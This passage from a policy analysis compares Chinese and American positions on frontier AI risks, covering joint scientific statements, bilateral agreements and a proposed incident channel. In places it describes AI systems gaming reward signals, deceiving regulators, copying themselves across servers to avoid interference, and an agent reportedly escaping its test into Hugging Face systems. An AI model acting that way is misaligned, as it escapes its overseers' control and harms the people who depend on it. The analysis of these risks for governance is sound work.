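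Li and Wu come close to the first step in the argument for sabotage when they predict that a handful of states will set the terms on which everyone else uses AI, but they recommend dialogue. Scientists who expect human-level AI to take decades have little reason to support sabotage now. Huang Tiejun predicted that it would arrive in about 2045, and Zhang Yaqin, the former head of Tsinghua's AI industry institute, said in December 2025 that it would take 15 to 20 years. These forecasts are weak evidence about government planning, since no official would announce a plan for sabotage, and AI has advanced quickly since both men spoke.

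Su and Jia make the more damaging point that AI rivals have not agreed on what to prevent. A threat to sabotage dangerous projects works only if both sides can tell which projects are dangerous. Li Yan's fear of misjudgment leads to a similar objection. If a transformer failed at a large data centre in Inner Mongolia, Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether an American agent had caused it.

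In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage, so states would probably make such threats anyway. They would use stabilising measures to reduce the danger. If they are right, the Chinese objections are reasons to negotiate clear limits, though only a Chinese reply could show whether Beijing would want to.

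### A small group with official listeners

Nobody appears to have published a count of Chinese articles on loss of control or extinction. Ge and colleagues counted papers, but mostly in English-language journals. The best general comparison comes from Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, who told the Carnegie Council in 2024 that leading Chinese experts were much more worried about frontier risks than the public, which generally expected AI to do more good than harm. Ng described the data on the public as weak.

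Without a count, the best evidence that the most alarmed group is small is that the same names recur. MIRI notes that Zeng Yi, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan all belong to the leadership of CnAISDA. Yao and Zhang Yaqin founded a series of AI safety meetings in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). Zeng led the Chinese side of the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a late-2025 report in which about 40 Chinese and foreign experts discussed threats to human survival and proposed emergency procedures for halting dangerous models.

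MIRI and Concordia AI, which collect such statements, have more reason to quote Zeng than Wu Hequan, because MIRI campaigns for an international agreement to stop superintelligence and Concordia AI promotes cooperation on safety. However, most of the statements Logogram quotes come from Chinese-language speeches and interviews for audiences in China, so the speakers were probably not performing for foreigners.

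The group is small but has influence in government. In 2023, long before most of the articles discussed here, China's UN ambassador told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In 2026 Xi called for measures against loss of control. TC260 warned in its September 2026 Framework, as quoted by MIRI, that AI was beginning to improve itself and that humans might lose control of the process. Concordia AI reports that TC260 had set up a working group on AI safety that March under Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who has long argued that safety should advance as fast as capability. CAICT added loss of control and deception to its safety tests in February, three months after ranking loss of control as a medium-to-low priority.

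Officials have accepted loss of control as a risk to monitor and prepare for, but not as a reason to stop developing AI. TC260's priority standards for 2026 cover agents, safety guardrails and data protection, with no separate item for loss of control. Initial results from CAICT's expanded tests concern agents that run on users' own devices.

Officials may also mean something broader by human control than the scientists do. An essay in the Party's leading theory journal, published the day before Xi's July speech, included preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI under human control, according to the DigiChina forum. This concern is closer to Li and Wu's fear of dependence than to Zeng's fear of extinction.

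## On which frontier risks do Chinese and Western positions converge?

A Chinese official and a Canadian computer scientist can both call for human control of AI and want quite different things, so shared phrases are weak evidence of agreement. Four tests, each harder to pass than the one before, give a better measure:

1. Both sides name the same hazard.
2. Both define it alike, so that they would count the same events as examples of it.
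3. Both accept the same remedy.
4. Both bear a cost for the remedy, by giving up money, secrecy, speed or a weapon they could have had.

Governments sometimes agree on a remedy before publicly defining the hazard. In September 2026 Beijing and Washington agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, though neither has said publicly what counts as an incident. Scientists can name a hazard, define it and recommend a remedy in one statement, but only governments and companies can pay for the remedy.

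### What scientists have signed together

The fullest joint text is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* on 20 May 2024. Its 25 authors, led by the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, included Xue Lan and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University. A week later, Tsinghua's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章* (2024) ("Professor Xue Lan Joins 25 Experts in Publishing a Major Article in Science") presented the English text alongside a Chinese translation.

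The scientists explain how people could lose control of AI. Developers train a system with a reward signal that captures their aim only roughly, so the system may learn to pursue the signal instead of the aim. A capable enough system might win people's trust, acquire resources and copy itself across servers worldwide to avoid interference. Companies and armies might also voluntarily hand power to such systems for efficiency. The worst outcome the scientists name is human extinction.

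"Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress" calls on large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. It also calls on governments to write rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain levels of capability and relax if progress slows. Developers would open their models to outside auditors from the start of development and would have to show that the risks were acceptable, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do.

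Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Stuart Russell had already begun the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. After the first meeting, at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, the participants asked governments to register models above a certain capability, including open-source copies, to monitor large data centres and to track AI incidents. They also wanted red lines that, if crossed, would require the immediate shutdown of a system and all its copies.

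The group drew some of those lines in Beijing in March 2024. Two of them bar AI systems from copying themselves autonomously and from deceiving regulators, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) lists all four founders among the signatories, along with Zhang Hongjiang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

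These scientists agree on the hazard, its definition and the remedy. Some remedies would be expensive. Registering every open copy of a strong model would burden Chinese companies, which publish many of the best ones, whereas the commerce ministry's draft export rules of October 2026 would make licences for open-source release almost automatic. The signatories would not pay these costs themselves. They are also few, since Yao and Zhang Yaqin signed both the *Science* paper and the Beijing statement.

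### Two comparisons of documents

Wasil and Durgin looked beyond this group. They searched in Chinese for "artificial general intelligence", used the results to find further terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and collected quotations from senior professors, company experts and officials. They did the same for the United States. In both countries they found people worried about AI escaping human control and about an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very quickly.

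Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, which excluded scholars who dismiss them, and they do not claim to be systematic. Their study therefore shows that such concern exists in both countries, but not how common it is. Its best Chinese evidence is a 2024 document that the standards committee TC260 wrote for Chinese companies, not for foreigners. It told providers of generative AI to be cautious with any model that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. However, the same document listed content that violates socialist values among the main risks, and Wasil and Durgin found nothing comparable on the American side.

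Siddiqui and colleagues were more systematic. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, including national policies, company white papers and the papers that companies publish with new models. They left out international declarations and think-tank reports to capture what each country says to its own people. Researchers fluent in both languages read the texts line by line and tagged each passage by risk and type of governance. Two of them rated the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

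They found at least moderate overlap on every major risk they tracked except privacy. Overlap was among the strongest on poor reliability and on limits to what users can learn about a system, though neither is a frontier risk in the narrow sense. Even where overlap was rated strong, the two sides could mean different things by the same term. American officials use "transparency" for the information available to a system's user, while China's 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms use it in a slightly different context.

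The sample is also unbalanced, with about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, and the team did not measure how consistently different people would have coded the same passage. Many of the American passages come from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. The Trump administration issued its own order and a memorandum on AI security in June 2026, which may have restored some of the American positions that overlapped with Chinese ones.

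### What the governments wrote and what they only said

Chinese and American officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first talks devoted to AI. They issued no joint text. According to their separate accounts, the American side raised misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side objected to American restrictions. Xi and Biden met in Lima that November, and each government stated in writing that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

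No official dialogue on AI followed for two years. After President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold one, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump said only that they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" (quoted in Wong, *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, 2026). The two governments also agreed on a relationship of "strategic stability", but Liu (2026) compared their accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and found that they meant different things by it.

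China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that AI came up next in trade negotiations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September. At the end of the visit, each government published its own list of results. The Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), included three agreements on AI: a China-US AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, a further exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also planned a memorandum on crisis communication.

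The American wording is nearly identical, but the White House wrote "SI", for super intelligence, wherever the Chinese wrote "AI". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two versions together and explains that "SI" is President Trump's preferred name for all AI. Readers of the American version might well think the governments had opened talks on systems far beyond human ability. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese list does not use it. The Chinese list also omits a promise to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", which Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

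Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the two leaders wanted people involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. A week later neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

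The written record therefore covers human control of nuclear decisions, a dialogue and an incident channel. Officials have also spoken of guardrails, joint action against misuse and human involvement in other military decisions, but these are not in the written record.

### Optimists and sceptics

MIRI published its collection of Chinese statements in July 2026, before most of these agreements, to show that China wants to coordinate. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would bring a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang asked for a framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible". Chinese leaders choose such words carefully, and after repeating them for years, they would damage their reputation at least slightly by refusing to talk.

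MIRI's selection of Chinese statements is open to objection. It quotes the foreign ministry's 2023 Initiative on an international institution for AI and Xi's July speech on loss of control, but omits the Initiative's opposition to "exclusive groups" and Xi's complaint about overstretching national security. Nearly all of its twelve entries are speeches, declarations and articles for foreign or diplomatic audiences, and none commits China to letting anyone inspect its laboratories.

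Chinese commentary can sound different when it is written for domestic readers. Asia Times (2026) reported that when news of the planned September talks broke in July, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for them because it feared losing the AI race. Two months earlier, an English-language commentary from Fudan University (2026) had called the prospects for cooperation promising.

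The sceptic's argument goes too far if it treats every warning as diplomacy. Siddiqui and colleagues left out international declarations and still found overlap, and TC260 addresses its warnings about AI escaping control to Chinese companies. Comparing texts that exist in both languages is a more direct way to check this.

Tsinghua's translation of the *Science* paper keeps the full warning about extinction but weakens the remedies. In the English original, the scientists say that regulators should mandate whistleblower protections and incident reporting. The Chinese text omits both. The scientists also say that regulators "can and should" require access for outside auditors, including on site. The translation drops "should" and "on site". The translator shortened other sentences in the same part of the paper, so haste may explain these changes.

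Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that published the glossary of AI risks, wrote an article for *Foreign Policy* in August 2026 with proposals for the coming talks. The centre posted a Chinese version, which it describes as for reference only. The English title is *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, and the Chinese title leaves out the distrust. In English, Xiao Qian names "misuse by nonstate actors" as the most promising subject for cooperation. The Chinese version has only "misuse" (滥用), though it mentions terrorists and criminal groups a little later. Unlike the Chinese term, the English category leaves out what the two governments might do to each other.

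In both languages, Xiao criticizes Beijing for not publicly setting out a clear agenda or specific goals for the dialogue, and says this has let the United States shape much of the discussion. The Chinese version softens only the last point, by adding "to some extent" (在一定程度上). Zeng Yi's January interview on superintelligence, by contrast, was milder in English than in Chinese. Across these three texts, neither language is consistently milder, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese authors express alarm only to foreigners.

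### Nuclear weapons

The governments come closest to agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. Both put the principle in writing, and both seem to take it to mean that a person, not an AI system, decides whether to use the weapons. But the sentence agreed in Lima does not cover AI's role in the steps before that decision. AI could sort radar and satellite data, judge that an attack was under way and recommend a response, and an officer with a few minutes to decide might simply accept the recommendation.

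Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in two ways in one interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", but also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first covers far more than the second. Both are broader than the Lima sentence but require less, because a person who approves a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision without necessarily controlling it. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in the interview as AsiaOne reported it.

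The shared remedy is therefore a promise that neither side can check. It requires little of either government, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make the launch decision. A more demanding version might restrict AI in early warning or give each side some information about the other's safeguards.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Scientists in both countries warn of the same danger. The *Science* paper warned that AI could give many people access to pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. In 2024, a bipartisan group of four American senators warned that AI could help people develop biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

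China's official statements cover these risks less evenly. The State Council's arms control white paper of 27 November 2025 calls the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent", but its sections on biological, nuclear and cyber issues do not mention risks from AI. Concordia AI suggests the drafters may have wanted to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had just hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. That is plausible, because TC260 had already listed the possibility that AI could help with biological and nuclear weapons as a risk.

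Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, describes the biological danger much as Western specialists do, warning that a model could make dangerous organisms easier to obtain or reconstruct if someone removes its safeguards by further training. Xiao Xi also points out that the Biological Weapons Convention has no binding verification system, and wants the UN to lead in strengthening cooperation.

Biological misuse may offer an opening with Washington. Although President Trump rejects global control of AI, he and a senior State Department official have supported using AI to verify the Biological Weapons Convention. Concordia AI sees possible common ground between this idea and Xiao Xi's proposals, but the two are separate, and nobody has yet turned them into a joint plan. Xiao Qian calls biological misuse a logical place to begin the bilateral talks, but none of the specific measures against misuse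 in the article concerns biology.

Both countries let inspectors into their chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Neither has accepted a constraint of this kind on AI. A shared rule on testing whether models can help with weapons, or on withholding the weights of models that fail, would be the first such constraint.

### Cyberattacks

Both governments worry about AI that finds and exploits flaws in software, and Chinese and Western testers measure it in similar ways. In November 2025 CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published tests of 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It rated two as high risk and nine as medium. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could do harm without any changes. Beijing has a small disincentive to publish such results about leading Chinese companies,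 so their publication counts against the view that it names these dangers only for show.

The two governments disagree about whose AI is dangerous, and each treats the other's products as part of the hazard. After Shenzhen, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Xiao Qian reports that China's national vulnerability database described a flaw in Anthropic's Claude as a backdoor, and that Alibaba then banned the model internally. Xiao also reports that American officials were considering extra security reviews of Chinese models.

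Xiao Qian's proposals try to work around this. The two governments would name kinds of critical infrastructure that deserve protection, draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activity, and agree on measures to reduce AI-enabled incidents affecting that infrastructure. The lists would apply to states only if "misuse" includes state actions, as it does in the Chinese version of the article. A list that covered only criminals would be easier to agree on but would leave out the attacks each side fears most from the other.

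So far the two governments have acted separately, through domestic measures that do not depend on what the other side does. China's draft export rules would ban the export of technology for AI-generated malicious code. The American order and memorandum of June 2026 promote testing of frontier models.

### Loss of control

At Bletchley in 2023, China, the United States and 27 other signatories warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Xi has since explicitly mentioned loss of control, while Washington has moved away from the subject. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), and many of the Americans who warn of the danger are scientists, company leaders or members of Congress.

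Even specialists define the term differently. Li Qiang, the military law scholar, uses a much broader definition than the *International AI Safety Report*. Xi has not said what he means by it. The public accounts of the Shenzhen meeting do not define superintelligence either, so the two presidents may not have been discussing the same thing.

The scientists agree on remedies, but the governments do not. Neither government has adopted the Dialogues' red lines, the compulsory shutdown of a system that crosses them, or the one-third share of research spending. Brian Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, suggests the smaller step of a joint committee of officials and outside experts that would keep an up-to-date list of warning signs, such as models that seek power or act against people. Xiao Qian proposes a regular technical working group to compare testing methods, incident reporting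 and rules for releasing models. Either would help produce a shared definition, and experts could compare methods without disclosing what their own laboratories' strongest models do.

### Reporting incidents

The incident channel is the only remedy for AI accidents that both governments have put in writing. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent said each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, but public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

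The missing definition could cause misunderstandings. TC260's emergency guidelines cover harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks. Xiao Qian's list for the channel includes unexpected behaviour by frontier models, serious AI-enabled cyber events, large failures in critical infrastructure and newly found vulnerabilities. Only cyberattacks clearly appear on both lists. If Beijing used the channel to report a wave of AI-written rumours and Washington used it to report an agent that had escaped from a test, each might think the other was misusing it.

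Xiao Qian argues that the channel still matters because a faulty warning or an AI system's unintended intrusion could look like a deliberate attack, and a government with little time and little trust might retaliate. As a first step, Xiao suggests naming emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. The article's example of cooperation is less persuasive. During a test, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and engineers contained it with help from an open model made by Z.ai. Anyone can download an open model, so the case supports open models more than it supports a government hotline.

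If engineers in California found that an unreleased agent had copied itself to rented servers in Guangzhou, a quick warning would help Chinese technicians remove it. The warning would also show Beijing how capable the model was and how badly its developer had contained it, so officials in Washington might prefer to wait. Sending it would be the first real sacrifice that cooperation required. Chinese officials would also need to answer. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

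Xiao Qian advised both governments to avoid new technology restrictions just before their talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The leaders met anyway, but the decision suggests that Washington was ready to give up little for the dialogue.

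The table gives the position of the two governments, and notes where scientists or scholars have gone further.

| Matter | Same hazard named | Same definition | Same remedy | Cost borne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Yes, in writing | Nearly; AI's part in warning and advice is open | Yes, a promise that neither can check | None visible |
| Biological and chemical misuse | Mostly; China's white paper names only chemicals | Close among scientists; governments have not set one | Existing treaties, but no joint rule for AI models | Chemical inspections, but nothing for AI |
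| AI-enabled cyberattack | Yes | No; each includes the other's products | Only in scholars' proposals | Small steps at home, none joint |
| Loss of control | At Bletchley; Trump has since dismissed the larger fear | No | Among scientists only | None |
| Incident notification | Yes | No; neither has defined an incident | Yes, a channel agreed in writing | None known |
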